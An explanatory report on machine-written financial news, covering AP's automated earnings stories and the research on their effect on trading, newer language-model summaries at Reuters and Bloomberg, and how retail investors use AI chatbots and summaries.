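# How machine-generated financial news changes market information and investor behavior

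## What machine-written financial news is and who reads it

Machine-written financial news is text about companies and markets that software produces, either by inserting numbers into fixed sentences or by running a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of writing that can write and summarise text. Most of this news covers earnings, which listed companies in the United States publish every quarter. Earnings news suits automation because companies publish results on announced dates and in much the same form each time, and reporters do not have time to cover thousands of these companies.

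*Forbes* announced automated earnings previews in 2012, according to the Tow Center's *The State of Automated Journalism in Newsrooms*. Two years later the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets republish, began automating its short articles on quarterly results. Language models followed about a decade later. Tech Brew's *Bloomberg's new AI tool aims to cut the drudge work* (2024) describes an early case in which Bloomberg, which sells data and news to finance professionals, started using a language model to summarise earnings reports. Older software had done this in a limited and formulaic way.

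### From press release to trade

On 2 November 2016 Inventure Foods, a small snack maker in Phoenix, reported a quarterly loss of $2.6 million, or 13 cents a share. Analysts had expected a profit of 3 cents. AP's software turned the results into a story of three short paragraphs, which Simmons (2017) reprinted in an article for Stanford's business school. A similar company's earnings report today would lead to a longer series of texts.

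When a company issues a press release, news agencies race to turn it into alerts, which are bare headlines for traders. Reuters publishes about 100,000 business alerts a month. Its in-house AI tool, Fact Genie, scans a release in under five seconds and suggests alerts, a Reuters manager said in *From lab to newsroom* (2025), an interview by WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. Reuters then aimed to publish the key alerts within 30 seconds. By July 2026 some went out in six to eight seconds, Roush (2026) reported on the trade site Talking Biz News. An editor has to approve each alert, according to WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025).

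In *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, AP's 2014 announcement, Colford described automated earnings stories of 150 to 300 words that software produces seconds after it receives the data. One of the researchers who studied the stories told Simmons that they reached readers a few hours after the press release, so most of the delay presumably came before the software ran. Yahoo Finance, the *Huffington Post*, *Investor's Business Daily* and other sites carried them, as did local papers. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how reporters at the *Battle Creek Enquirer* in Michigan added local context to AP's earnings stories on Kellogg. It also describes one reader of the Kellogg stories, a retired employee of the company who owned the stock and glanced at the results each quarter.

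A news site or terminal may now put an AI summary above the article, and a chatbot may use the article to answer a question about the company. In December 2026, AP (2026) announced an agreement with Apple that makes AP news available to users of Siri AI, Apple's assistant.

Almost none of these later texts add new facts. The AP story on Inventure reported the loss alongside the analysts' average estimate and the share price over the past year, but all of that was already public. One of the main questions in the research is whether repeating public information can still move a market.

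Trading programs mostly act before the full article appears. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which distributes Reuters news to financial firms, sells a feed of machine-readable headlines to funds that trade on events. It delivers the feed at New York's trading centre to reduce transmission time, according to LSEG's *Human generated. Machine readable*. A program can therefore buy or sell hours before a small shareholder opens the story on Yahoo Finance.

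News analytics software turns the words of a headline into numbers that a program can act on. LSEG's version covers 40,000 companies in English and scores each text for sentiment (whether it is good or bad for the company), relevance (whether the company is the subject or is only mentioned) and novelty (whether the text repeats earlier ones). In an example with invented figures, an alert about Inventure's loss might receive a sentiment of −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, a relevance of 1 and a high novelty score. A fund's program might sell whenever a relevant, new text has a sentiment below −0.5. The program would ignore the automated story a few hours later because, despite having nearly the same sentiment, it would have a low novelty score.

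### Templates and language models

Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automating the News*, compares the simplest automated writing to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill the gaps in a ready-made text. A template for the Inventure story might read: "COMPANY on DAY reported a PROFIT-OR-LOSS of AMOUNT in its QUARTER. The results VERDICT Wall Street expectations." Most of the gaps take a value straight from a data field, but VERDICT needs a rule. The program subtracts the analysts' estimate from the actual figure (−13 cents minus 3 cents gives −16 cents) and prints "missed" because the result is negative.

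AP's version had many more rules than this. Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw the work, had to decide in advance which storylines the data could produce and exactly how wide a gap counted as large, since the size of the gap affected the wording and whether a miss went into the headline. The numbers came from Zacks Investment Research, whose analysts took them from press releases and regulatory filings. A program called Wordsmith then assembled the sentences from a fixed stock of phrases. Editors checked every story in the first quarter, but after that most went out with no human review.

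A system like this can print only what its designers wrote and what its data fields hold, so nearly all its mistakes come from the data. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the algorithm itself had caused only two published errors. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP update from the first year, she said that almost all the remaining errors came from wrongly entered numbers. She also said there were fewer errors than when people wrote the stories, though she declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. In the best-known failure, in July 2015, the data feed missed a 7-for-1 split of Netflix's shares, and the software reported that the price had fallen 71 percent.

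A language model instead receives the press release as text, calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The release makes some words far more probable than others, but the procedure doesn't restrict the output to what the release supports. A model summarising Inventure's results could add that the loss reflected weak demand, because losses often do, even if the company had given no reason. AP warned staff about this tendency to "hallucinate" in its first guidelines on generative AI (Poynter, 2023).

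The same freedom makes language models useful. A template can explain a result only if somebody has already put the explanation into a data field, and AP left causes out of its automated stories to protect their accuracy. Super Summaries, the AI-assisted earnings format that Reuters launched in July 2025, has sections on what drove the results, the outlook and analyst coverage, according to LSEG's *Reuters Super Summaries*. A person or some other check then has to catch any driver that the company never mentioned.

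In their public statements from 2025 and 2026, the large financial news providers mostly describe using language models with a person checking the output. Reuters' chief technology officer, Ramachandran, writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that the agency puts AI-generated bullet points on 94 percent of its major stories, whereas 33 percent had bullet points before the tool existed. He also writes that Super Summaries have added more than 3,600 companies to its earnings coverage. According to LSEG's factsheet, journalists oversee every Super Summary before publication. LSEG also sells News Briefs, which *Spotting the hidden alpha* describes as generative-AI summaries of company announcements "delivered at a high velocity", but its promise of journalistic oversight is for the Reuters product.

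In January 2025, Bloomberg began putting three AI-generated bullet points at the top of its own news stories (Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries*), and it later extended them to articles from other sources (InPublishing). The *Wall Street Journal* does much the same and tells readers that an editor has checked the result (Roush, 2025). AP's July 2026 rules allow AI for headlines and story summaries if a journalist reviews all output (MediaPost, 2026, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines*). AP's detailed accounts of its template service date from 2014 and 2015.

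### Investors and market terms

Retail investors trade for their own accounts. Institutional investors are organisations such as pension funds and hedge funds, which trade large sums for others and pay for terminals and fast feeds. Elizabeth Blankespoor, who studied AP's rollout of automated stories, told Simmons that nobody could see who read them, but that the readers were probably not professionals at Bloomberg terminals.

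Suppose a snack maker's shares are worth either $11 or $9, with equal odds, depending on results due tomorrow. A dealer offers to buy shares at $9.98 and sell them at $10.02. The 4-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. The dealer offers 500 shares at $10.02 and more at $10.06. The number available at a given price is the market's depth. An investor who wants 800 shares buys 500 at the first price and 300 at the second, and pays $8,028. If all 800 had been available at $10.02, the investor would have paid $8,016. Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price, so a stock with a narrow spread and a lot of depth is liquid.

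The spread exists partly because some traders know more than the dealer. Let 2 traders in 100 already know the results. They buy only if the shares are worth $11 and sell only if they are worth $9. The other 98 are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the firm's value (they need cash, or they liked a post on a forum) and buy as often as they sell. An order to buy is then slightly more likely if the news is good: 51 percent of orders are purchases when the shares are worth $11, and 49 percent when they are worth $9. A dealer who has just received such an order should value the share at 0.51 × $11 + 0.49 × $9 = $10.02, which is the selling price above. With 10 informed traders in 100 the same sum gives $10.10, and the spread widens to 20 cents. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out this reasoning in 1985, and it explains why news that puts everyone on the same footing ought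 to make trading cheaper. (Real spreads also cover the dealer's costs.)

Now the results come out and they are bad, so the shares are worth $9. Price discovery is the process that moves the price from $10 towards $9, and it can take five seconds or two days. Price informativeness is how much an observer can learn about the firm's value from the price. If programs react to the headline and nobody reads the rest of the release, the price might drop to $9.60 within five seconds and stay there, still 60 cents too high. A price that takes a week to reach $9 is more informative in the end.

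### How researchers isolate the effect of a text

Much of the evidence on news and prices comes from event studies, which measure how far a share price departed from its expected movement when news came out. If a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market and the market falls 1 percent, the expected fall is 1.2 percent. If the shares fall 6 percent that day, the "abnormal return" is −4.8 percent. Averaging over hundreds of announcements removes most of the effect of unrelated events at each company. Timing has to be exact, because a study is invalid if it credits a text with a price move that happened before publication. LSEG advertises its news archive for this work with timestamps to the millisecond.

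Event studies measure the reaction to a piece of news very well, but they are much worse at measuring the reaction to an *article* about the news. The article appears at almost the same time as the news, and editors choose to write about companies that already interest people.

A natural experiment helps here. In a natural experiment, an event outside investors' control changes things for some companies but not others, at least for a while. AP's rollout of automated stories was one. From October 2014, AP extended the stories to more and more small companies it had never covered, because software had made the stories cheap to produce, not because those companies had become more newsworthy.

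Researchers use such an event to estimate the stories' effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose trading around an earnings announcement rises from 100,000 to 130,000 shares in the newly covered companies, and from 100,000 to 118,000 in companies still waiting for coverage. The second rise is an estimate of how much trading would have increased anyway, so subtracting it from the first leaves 12,000 shares as the estimated effect of the stories. (These figures are invented, though the real study did find that trading went up.) The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the stories. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand.

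*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that used as natural experiments ChatGPT outages and Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which both took the tool away from people who had been relying on it.

### Where the human part ends

If machine-written news means text that software composed, whether or not a person checked it, many products are mixtures. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a case that is fairly easy to classify, in which a journalist writes the story, a model summarises it and a journalist edits the summary. Only the summary is machine-written, but it is all that many readers will see.

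An article that a person edits from an AI draft is harder to classify, because the finished version may keep most of the draft or almost none of it. Reuters has a tool that combines a press release and an interview transcript into a first draft, according to Digiday. *The Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, also uses AI to draft articles, according to the Pew Research Center.

In other cases, a journalist writes the headline and software distributes it. LSEG's feed can carry it into a trading program with no other person involved. Even these headlines are not always purely human writing, because one may have begun as a Fact Genie suggestion that an editor approved within seconds. Reuters' editor-in-chief said in March 2026 that the tool now also makes some of the agency's first "urgents" from press releases, Roush (2026) reported.

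Labels identify some machine-written texts, but many texts that investors read have no label, and only 12 percent of Americans told Pew that they were extremely or very confident they could recognise AI-generated content. Researchers therefore use detection software. Hirshleifer and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on text from two sites where investors discuss shares: Seeking Alpha, whose editors review each article, and WallStreetBets, a loosely run Reddit forum.

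GPTZero combines several signals to detect AI-written text. One is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), so a text in which every word had a one-in-four chance scores 4. Machine text tends to score low because language models mostly choose high-probability words. Another signal is burstiness, the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence, which tends to be greater in human writing. GPTZero also uses a neural network to classify individual sentences, and it compares the text with a large body of existing writing so that it doesn't label a famous quotation or a stock legal clause AI-written just because it is predictable.

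To test GPTZero on investors' writing, Hirshleifer and colleagues collected posts and articles from before ChatGPT existed, which people must have written. They then had language models use old *Wall Street Journal* news to write texts in the style of the two sites. GPTZero classified 98 percent of the texts correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that it flags, was 0.99 out of 1. Two other teams whose work they cite also found it accurate, one on general text and one on financial reports.

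A detector that is 98 percent accurate can still mislead when AI text is rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 documents are AI-written and the detector misclassifies 2 percent of both AI and human documents. It catches 294 of the 300 but also flags 194 human documents, so about 40 percent of its flags are wrong. GPTZero seems to flag fewer human documents than this in practice, because the average probability it assigned to Seeking Alpha articles was close to zero in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Its scores are still safer for measuring how AI use changes across thousands of posts than for judging any single author. The validation sample also compared human texts with wholly generated ones, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector handles AI drafts that a person has reworked, which may well be the most common kind of AI text by now.

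## What automated earnings stories did to trading

Researchers could identify AP's automated earnings stories without detection software. Each story ended with a line crediting Automated Insights, the company whose software wrote it, and AP worked with the researchers, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). It was harder to separate investors' reaction to an article from their reaction to the results it described.

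### Repeating facts and adding them

A news article can add information, for example when a reporter learns that a company has lost its biggest customer. It can also combine public facts, such as a company's profit, the analysts' forecast and the recent share price. Researchers call this synthesis. They use the term dissemination for bringing public facts to people who would otherwise have missed them. Investors could do the synthesis themselves from the press release, forecasts and a price chart, but doing that for twenty companies every quarter takes time, and many investors have never heard of most small companies.

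Journalists choose which facts go first, and their editors cover only some companies, so readers can learn something just from the fact that an article was written. Between 2012 and 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* covered fewer than 1 percent of US listed companies' earnings announcements, and Dow Jones Newswires, a specialist service, wrote articles on fewer than 18 percent.

If trading rises 60 percent after announcements that get an article and 20 percent after those that don't, the articles might have caused the 40-point gap, or editors might have picked companies whose results were surprising enough to cause heavy trading anyway. *The Impact of Media Coverage on Voluntary Disclosure* (Lock, 2020) describes this as the main difficulty in such research, since an event that the researcher can't observe may drive both the coverage and the outcome. Controlling for a company's size and profit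 only partly helps, because no dataset records everything an editor saw.

One way around the problem is to study coverage that changed for reasons unrelated to the company. Lock used the *Journal*'s 2007 redesign and its 2008 takeover by News Corp to test whether press coverage leads managers to publish more forecasts of their own. More coverage was associated with more forecasts, and the link was stronger for headline-only news flashes than for full articles, which suggests that dissemination mattered more than anything the reporters added. *Beyond attention* (Li, 2018) used random differences in how prominently journalists saw each press release. Doubling the coverage increased searches of EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, by 31 percent over two days, and the number of analysts issuing forecasts by 78 percent. Coverage can therefore prompt other people to gather information.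 But ordinary press coverage may contain original reporting, so neither result isolates the effect of pure repetition, which AP's software allowed researchers to test more cleanly.

### The rollout as a natural experiment

AP first tried the software in July 2014 on large companies such as Hasbro, Honeywell and General Electric, according to The Drum's *AP pioneer autonomous software generated news articles* (2014). The wider rollout began that October. By late 2015 AP was covering more than 4,000 earnings announcements a quarter, up from about 400.

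AP mostly started with the biggest companies and worked down to a minimum market value of $75 million, according to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Automation at The Associated Press*. A company's starting date therefore depended mainly on its size and on how soon the software could handle its industry.

*Robo-journalism and Capital Markets*, a working paper by Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu, used these starting dates. The revised version, published in the *Review of Accounting Studies* in 2018, covers 2,268 companies from early 2012 to late 2015. Their median market value was $250 million, according to the Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, and AP had not covered their earnings before automation. About two-thirds of them began to receive automated stories during the study, in five groups that started in successive quarters.

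The comparison group changed every quarter because it consisted of companies that had not yet received a story and the third of companies that never did. An outside influence could have produced a false result only by reaching the five groups in the same order as AP's stories.

The study excluded 210 companies that AP reporters had written about every quarter before automation. Their median market value was $26.5 billion, about a hundred times that of the companies studied, and nearly all of them switched to automated stories at the same time, which left no good comparison group. The findings therefore apply to small companies that went from no AP story to an automated one, and they are little evidence of what happens when software replaces a reporter.

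AP did not assign starting dates at random, so the researchers checked whether trading, liquidity and their other measures had moved in parallel across the groups before the stories began. They had, except in the last group, 23 companies whose stories started in the fourth quarter of 2015. Most of these were mining companies, electric utilities or banks, whose accounts probably needed extra rules in the software. Excluding this group left the results essentially unchanged.

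A second limitation is that the researchers could establish only a minimum for how widely AP's automated stories spread, because the main news databases omit them and many websites delete them after a few weeks or months. The estimates show the effect of AP publishing a story, averaged over stories that many people read and stories that perhaps nobody did. The effect on an investor who actually read one could be much larger.

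### A story with nothing new in it

Inventure Foods, the snack maker from the previous section, shows why the researchers could treat the stories as pure repetition. On 30 October 2014 the company published its third-quarter results at about 8 am. AP's story carries the time 10:40 am. If both are New York times, the stock market had been open for 70 minutes when the story appeared. Everything in it was available elsewhere:

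| What the story reported | Where it was already public |
|---|---|
| Profit of $3.1 million, or 15 cents a share; 11 cents after adjustment for one-off gains; revenue of $72.6 million | The company's results, about 8 am |
| Average forecasts of 13 cents a share and $73.6 million in revenue | Zacks Investment Research |
| Shares up 2 percent since January and 19 percent over 12 months | Past share prices |
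| Results below Wall Street's expectations | Follows from the rows above by subtraction |

Analysts usually leave one-off items out of their forecasts, so the right figure to compare with the 13-cent forecast for Inventure was 11 cents, which excludes those items. The company had missed by 2 cents, or about 15 percent, but a shareholder who saw "15 cents" in the results and knew of the forecast might have concluded that it had beaten expectations. AP's software made the right comparison for every reader, which shows that synthesis can be useful without adding new facts.

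A story about the same company from a non-AP outlet, RTT Financial News, included judgments that AP's template left out. In August 2012 RTT reported that Inventure's quarterly profit had risen to 8 cents a share from 5 cents a year earlier, mainly because revenue had grown by 10.1 percent. The headline was about the rise in profit, and the story mentioned further down that revenue of $48.02 million was slightly below the forecast of $48.49 million. The writer had put the more favourable of two comparisons in the headline and had given a cause. Neither choice is wrong, but each could influence a reader independently of the numbers. AP's stories used fixed rules to choose comparisons and gave no causes.

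The study's search of two news databases turned up no earnings article on Inventure's October 2014 results, so AP's story may have been the only one an ordinary investor could easily come across.

### More trading, mostly by small investors

After automated stories about a company began to appear, abnormal trading volume around its earnings announcements rose by about 11 percent on average compared with companies that had no such stories. Abnormal volume is trading beyond what is normal for that company's shares.

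The estimate was much larger in an early draft. In December 2016, Nieman Lab reported a rise of about 38 percent, but by February 2017 the researchers were giving Simmons the figure of 11 percent, which also appears in the published paper. The estimate stayed positive, but such a large drop suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on which companies a study includes and how it measures trading, so the sign is more reliable than the exact figure. According to the early draft, the effect grew for several quarters after a company's first story, as one might expect if investors needed time to notice the new coverage.

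The researchers concluded that retail investors were the most likely source of the extra trading. They had to infer this from prices because public records of US trades don't name the buyer or seller. Brokers often send small investors' orders to firms that fill them off-exchange at a price slightly better than the public one, for example $10.0199 when the exchange offers $10.02. Institutions' off-exchange trades usually happen at a whole cent or half a cent. The researchers therefore counted off-exchange trades at other fractions of a cent as retail, excluding those between 0.4 and 0.6 cents to be safe.

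This method misses many retail trades. About half of small investors' trades come from limit orders, which specify the worst price the investor will accept. Brokers send many of the limit orders that can't be filled at once to the public exchanges, where they look like anyone else's. An investor who read the Inventure story and placed an order to buy if the price fell to $12 would not appear in the count. The true retail response was probably larger than measured. The timing also suggests this, because professionals had the numbers within seconds and had little reason to wait for a story that arrived hours later.

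Chen, Liu and Zhuang (2024) reached similar conclusions from the same rollout in *News by AI, Gains for All*. They found that the stories increased retail investors' participation and responsiveness and improved liquidity. They also warned that retail investors may become desensitised to automated news, which would work against the growing effect in Blankespoor and colleagues' early draft. AP's rollout could show the effect of the first few stories about a neglected company, but it is a poorer guide to the effect of the fortieth.

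### Whether more trading made a better market

The 11 percent rise in trading was not necessarily an improvement. DeHaan warned Simmons that trading also rises when unsophisticated investors overreact to limited news and move the price.

Trading can also rise because investors disagree. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) models this effect. Traders in the model start with no shares and buy or sell alongside noise traders. Volume is half the total of shares bought and sold, since every purchase is someone else's sale, and it grows as demands spread further from their average. In the model, a public analyst's report that traders interpret differently therefore increases trading compared with an otherwise similar market without the report.

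Investors can read the same story about Inventure differently. One may notice that the company missed its forecast and sell, while another may see that the shares had gained 19 percent in a year and buy. Their trade adds to volume, but the price may end up no closer to what the company is worth.

Depth is better evidence that the market improved. Blankespoor and colleagues found that depth, the number of shares investors could trade at the quoted price, rose after the automated stories began. They thought depth was more likely than the bid-ask spread to show a change, because electronic trading had already narrowed spreads.

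The dealer example from the previous section illustrates why depth helps show who was trading. With 2 informed traders in 100, the dealer had to sell at $10.02 to cover expected losses to people who already knew the results. If 11 uninformed traders joined, 2 in 111 would be informed, and a price of about $10.018 would cover those losses. US exchanges quoted prices in whole cents at the time, so the posted price might well stay at $10.02. The dealer would then make a little money on the average trade and could offer, say, 600 shares at that price instead of 500. If all 11 newcomers had instead known the results, 13 in 111 would be informed, and the dealer would have to charge about $10.12 or offer fewer shares.

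The rise in both depth and volume is therefore what one would expect if the newcomers were ordinary investors with no private knowledge. The researchers give a similar explanation, according to the Foster School of Business. Large investors could see that the extra trading came from retail investors reacting to old news, so they did not need to fear that somebody knew something they had missed. Simmons also reports no sign that prices became more volatile. Blankespoor suggested to him that the stories introduced some investors to companies they hadn't known and made it easier for others to keep track of their holdings.

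Automated earnings stories made shares in small companies cheaper to trade, which matters to anyone who owns them. But lower trading costs don't show whether prices came to reflect the companies' value more accurately. If the new traders had no special knowledge, their orders could not directly add new information to prices.

The researchers tested one part of this, the speed of price discovery, with a measure called intraperiod timeliness. It adds up the fractions of the eventual price change that had happened by the end of each day. Suppose a share price is $1 lower three days after the results. If it was down 80 cents after the first day and 90 cents after the second, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.7. If it was down 50 cents and then 75 cents, the score is 2.25. A price that was down $1.20, then $1.10, then $1 would score 3.3, more than the 3.0 for an immediate fall of exactly $1, so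 the researchers adjusted the measure to avoid counting overreaction as speed.

They found no evidence that the stories made price discovery faster or slower. In the Foster account, deHaan attributed this to professionals having the results "within seconds", so the large price movements are over before the stories appear online. The result also counts against the worry that new retail traders would overreact and distort prices for days.

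Other researchers have found that press coverage does speed up price discovery. Lock cites Twedt, who found that wider newswire distribution of managers' forecasts made investors react faster, and Peress, who found that coverage reduced the slow drift in prices after earnings announcements. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since a newswire can reach professional traders before they have acted on the news.

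The null result does not show that the effect is zero. The timeliness measure is built from daily returns, so it can't detect a change that lasts only minutes. It also treats the price at the end of the window as the right one, so it can't detect whether investors settled on the wrong price.

### Stocks that moved together

A later thesis on the same rollout, using the same difference-in-differences approach, also found that the stories made companies more visible and their shares more liquid. But the prices of the covered stocks moved more closely together afterwards. The author interprets this as a sign that prices came to reflect relatively more information about the market and the industry, and relatively less about the individual company.

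Researchers usually measure a stock's comovement by the share of the variance in its returns that the market and its industry explain. If a stock's returns have a variance of 100 units, of which 20 come from the market and industry and 80 from the company itself, the common share is 20 percent. If the company's part then falls to 60 while the common part stays at 20, the common share rises to 25 percent, and the price has probably lost information about the company. If the common part instead grows to 25 while the company's part stays at 80, the common share also rises, to almost 24 percent, but no information about the company has been lost. The price may have begun to reflect economic news that it previously didn't because hardly anyone traded the stock.

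The word "relatively" in the thesis allows for either case, and the finding of greater liquidity makes the more harmless one plausible. Still, it is odd that stories about single companies should make stocks behave more alike. The new investors may have traded these shares based on a general mood about the market, which would make the stocks move together even if nobody copied anyone. A rise in comovement alone can't distinguish this shared mood from herding.

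The thesis is compatible with Blankespoor and colleagues' result on price discovery. They measured how quickly prices adjusted in the days around an earnings announcement, whereas comovement describes what moves prices in general. A stock's price can adjust to quarterly results as quickly as before and still follow the market more closely for the rest of the quarter. There is therefore good evidence that automated stories lowered the cost of trading small companies' stocks, but it is unproven that they made those stocks' prices more informative.

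### From templates to language models

The dissemination effect is probably the one that carries over best to language models. If small investors trade more in a company once they can read about it, they have no obvious reason to care whether a template or a language model wrote the text. The closest current parallel is first-time coverage, such as that of the 3,600 companies Reuters says Super Summaries added. But professionals who already have the results on a terminal would gain little from it, and AP's rollout gives no reason to expect them to trade much more. An AI summary on top of an article that people would have read anyway spreads even less new information.

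The conclusion that the text added nothing applies poorly to stories written by language models. AP's editors set the storylines and wording in advance for every company, whereas a language model generates them anew for each text. It may lead with revenue growth for one company and a missed forecast for another, or give a cause for the results. If a share price moves after such a summary, researchers can't assume that investors reacted only to repeated facts, because the summary may have changed how investors understood those facts.

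AP's data were also unusually good. DeHaan called it crucial that they came from a reliable source that people had checked, and told the Foster School that source data are "easy to manipulate". The Tow Center reports that AP's move into college sports proved harder than expected because coaches often entered the statistics and nobody verified them strictly. Those stories still came from templates. A language model that summarises whatever documents it retrieves may be using material closer in quality to the coaches' statistics than to Zacks's figures.

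Yajie Chen's doctoral dissertation (2026) provides some evidence of what happens when software spreads a company's message without neutral rules. Chen studied social media bots that interacted with companies' tweets about their earnings. Where bots spread the tweets, share prices rose in the short term and then fell back, probably because the bots amplified investors' overreaction to the companies' optimistic wording. The effect was stronger for companies with more retail investors and for less transparent companies.

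The bots and AP's software both spread public earnings news, partly to small investors, but the price rise reversed with the bots, while AP's stories produced no sign of overreaction. The most likely reason is the difference in content. The bots passed on the company's own description of its results, whereas AP's template judged the results by comparing them with an outside forecast. A language model working from a press release could take either approach. If it keeps the release's cheerful wording, its effect on small investors may be closer to that of the bots.

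## What investors take from AI summaries and chatbots

AP's automated stories mostly saved small investors the trouble of finding out that a company had published its results. The stories left out causes, so they were little help to someone who wanted to know why profits had fallen or whether the fall would last. Language models offer help with those questions, and their advocates claim that ordinary investors can now understand a company's filings without a professional's time or training.

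### The cost of reading a public document

Processing cost is the time and skill an investor needs to turn a public document into a judgement about a company. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2020) divides it into the costs of monitoring for a disclosure, acquiring it and analysing it. A shareholder has to learn that an annual report is out, find the relevant figures and work out what they mean. Because this is work, a published filing can behave like private information that only some investors make the effort to obtain. Prices therefore can't reflect filings perfectly. If they did, investors would gain nothing by reading filings, so nobody would read them and their contents could not get into prices.

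The cost of reading annual reports matters most to small investors. These reports run to about 200 pages in China and a similar length in the United States, according to *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024). To take an invented example, suppose a shareholder owns $5,000 of a company's stock and would need six hours to read its report. At $25 an hour, the reading costs $150. If it improves the shareholder's decision by 1 percent of the holding on average, the shareholder gains only $50, so it makes sense not to read the report. A fund that owns $50 million of the same stock would gain $500,000 from the same six hours of reading.

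Now suppose a language model produces a summary that takes ten minutes to read, which costs about $4 of the shareholder's time, and keeps half of the benefit, or $25. If the shareholder doesn't trust the summary and spends an hour checking it against the report, the cost rises to $29, more than the benefit. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, a study of GPT's earnings forecasts, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI may shift the difficulty from processing information to evaluating what the model produces.

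The claim that AI lowers processing costs for investors assumes that AI summaries keep what matters in the document, that readers understand it, and that they then make better decisions. Evidence for one of these assumptions doesn't establish the others, because investors can misread a faithful summary, or understand it and still trade badly.

### What investors ask AI for

*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that 47 percent of 2,175 retail investors surveyed had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. About a third of those users, or roughly 15 percent of everyone surveyed, did so at least weekly. They used it most often to interpret financial data (44 percent of users) and to define financial terms (41 percent), and 40 percent had used it on news articles. The most common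 worry, which 54 percent of investors mentioned, was whether the answers were reliable and accurate.

About half the respondents came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and the rest from Public, a brokerage app with its own chatbot. The researchers accept that these respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the typical investor, so the 47 percent figure was probably too high for all retail investors at the time. It is probably too low now, because AI use has grown a lot since 2024.

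Records of what people typed are better evidence than survey answers, which depend on memory. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant also classified more than 40,000 questions that investors had put to Public's chatbot, and the most common kind asked for an explanation, such as "How healthy are their margins?" A much larger study, by Ecker and three co-authors, covers 1.7 million stock-related queries on one of China's biggest AI platforms. Two of them describe it in HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. They sorted the queries into tasks that closely match the parts of processing cost, and a query could involve more than one:

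| Task | Share of queries | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 38.8 percent | To learn what is happening or which stocks to watch |
| Acquisition | 44.5 percent | To find specific information |
| Integration | 77.6 percent | To have it explained, compared or assessed |

Investors in this sample therefore used AI mostly for analysis, work that AP's stories did little to reduce. Only 3.3 percent of their queries were requests for a summary, so a study of summaries covers only part of what investors get from AI. Many investors may still read AI summaries, because publishers such as Bloomberg now put them above articles whether or not the reader wants one.

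Most people's use was shallow. Forty percent of the Chinese users asked a single stock-related question and only 8.5 percent asked more than 20, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. Those who continued tended to move from general questions to specific ones about financial statements or competitors. When an early answer mentioned a measure such as return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital, the user was more likely to ask about that measure later. The researchers see this as a sign of learning. Another possible explanation is that knowledgeable users ask questions that prompt such answers.

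Chatbot queries rose around earnings announcements and other company events and closely followed press coverage, so many users seem to have learned of an event from the media before asking the chatbot what it meant. If the news story was also machine-written, the investor gets both the facts and their interpretation from software.

### Whether a summary keeps what matters

The largest test of accuracy among these studies used general news, not financial news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) had three AI-equipped browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, each summarise the same 13,777 articles. A language model split the summaries into sentences and judged whether the original article supported, contradicted or could not verify each sentence. On average, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences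 in a summary.

Some of the other 17.2 percent may be true background that can't be verified from the article. But one wrong sentence in a short summary can mislead an investor. If each sentence in a five-sentence summary independently had an 82.8 percent chance of full support, only 39 percent of such summaries would be fully supported. Unsupported sentences probably cluster in particular summaries, which would make the real share higher. Summaries that an editor checks, like those in the *Wall Street Journal*, should also be more accurate than a browser's.

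An accurate summary can still mislead by leaving out important information. A summary of Inventure's 2014 results would have done this if it had given the profit of 15 cents a share but not the adjusted profit of 11 cents.

Selection matters even more when a model summarises a whole market. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write daily market briefs, but the more than 2,000 available articles were too many to practically give the model at once. The researchers ranked the previous day's stocks by volatility, trading volume and the balance of institutional buying and selling, and gave the model news about the top-ranked ones. This filter is reasonable, but it favours stocks that already have investors' attention, so it would rarely include the small companies that gained most from AP's coverage.

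Models may also identify the right passages without drawing the right conclusion. Li and colleagues found that GPT's attention to the narrative parts of earnings releases was consistent and resembled people's, but was not always associated with more accurate forecasts. They also found that GPT's numerical reasoning ability varied a lot by context. Newer models are much better at quantitative work, so the finding about numerical reasoning may already be out of date.

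*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported a far more favourable result, and researchers could cite it for more than two years. The paper used ChatGPT to summarise complex company disclosures. It reported that the summaries were much shorter than the originals, made good news sound better and bad news worse, and explained the stock market's reaction better. It also proposed a measure of "bloat", or padding, and associated it with less efficient prices and bigger differences in what investors knew.

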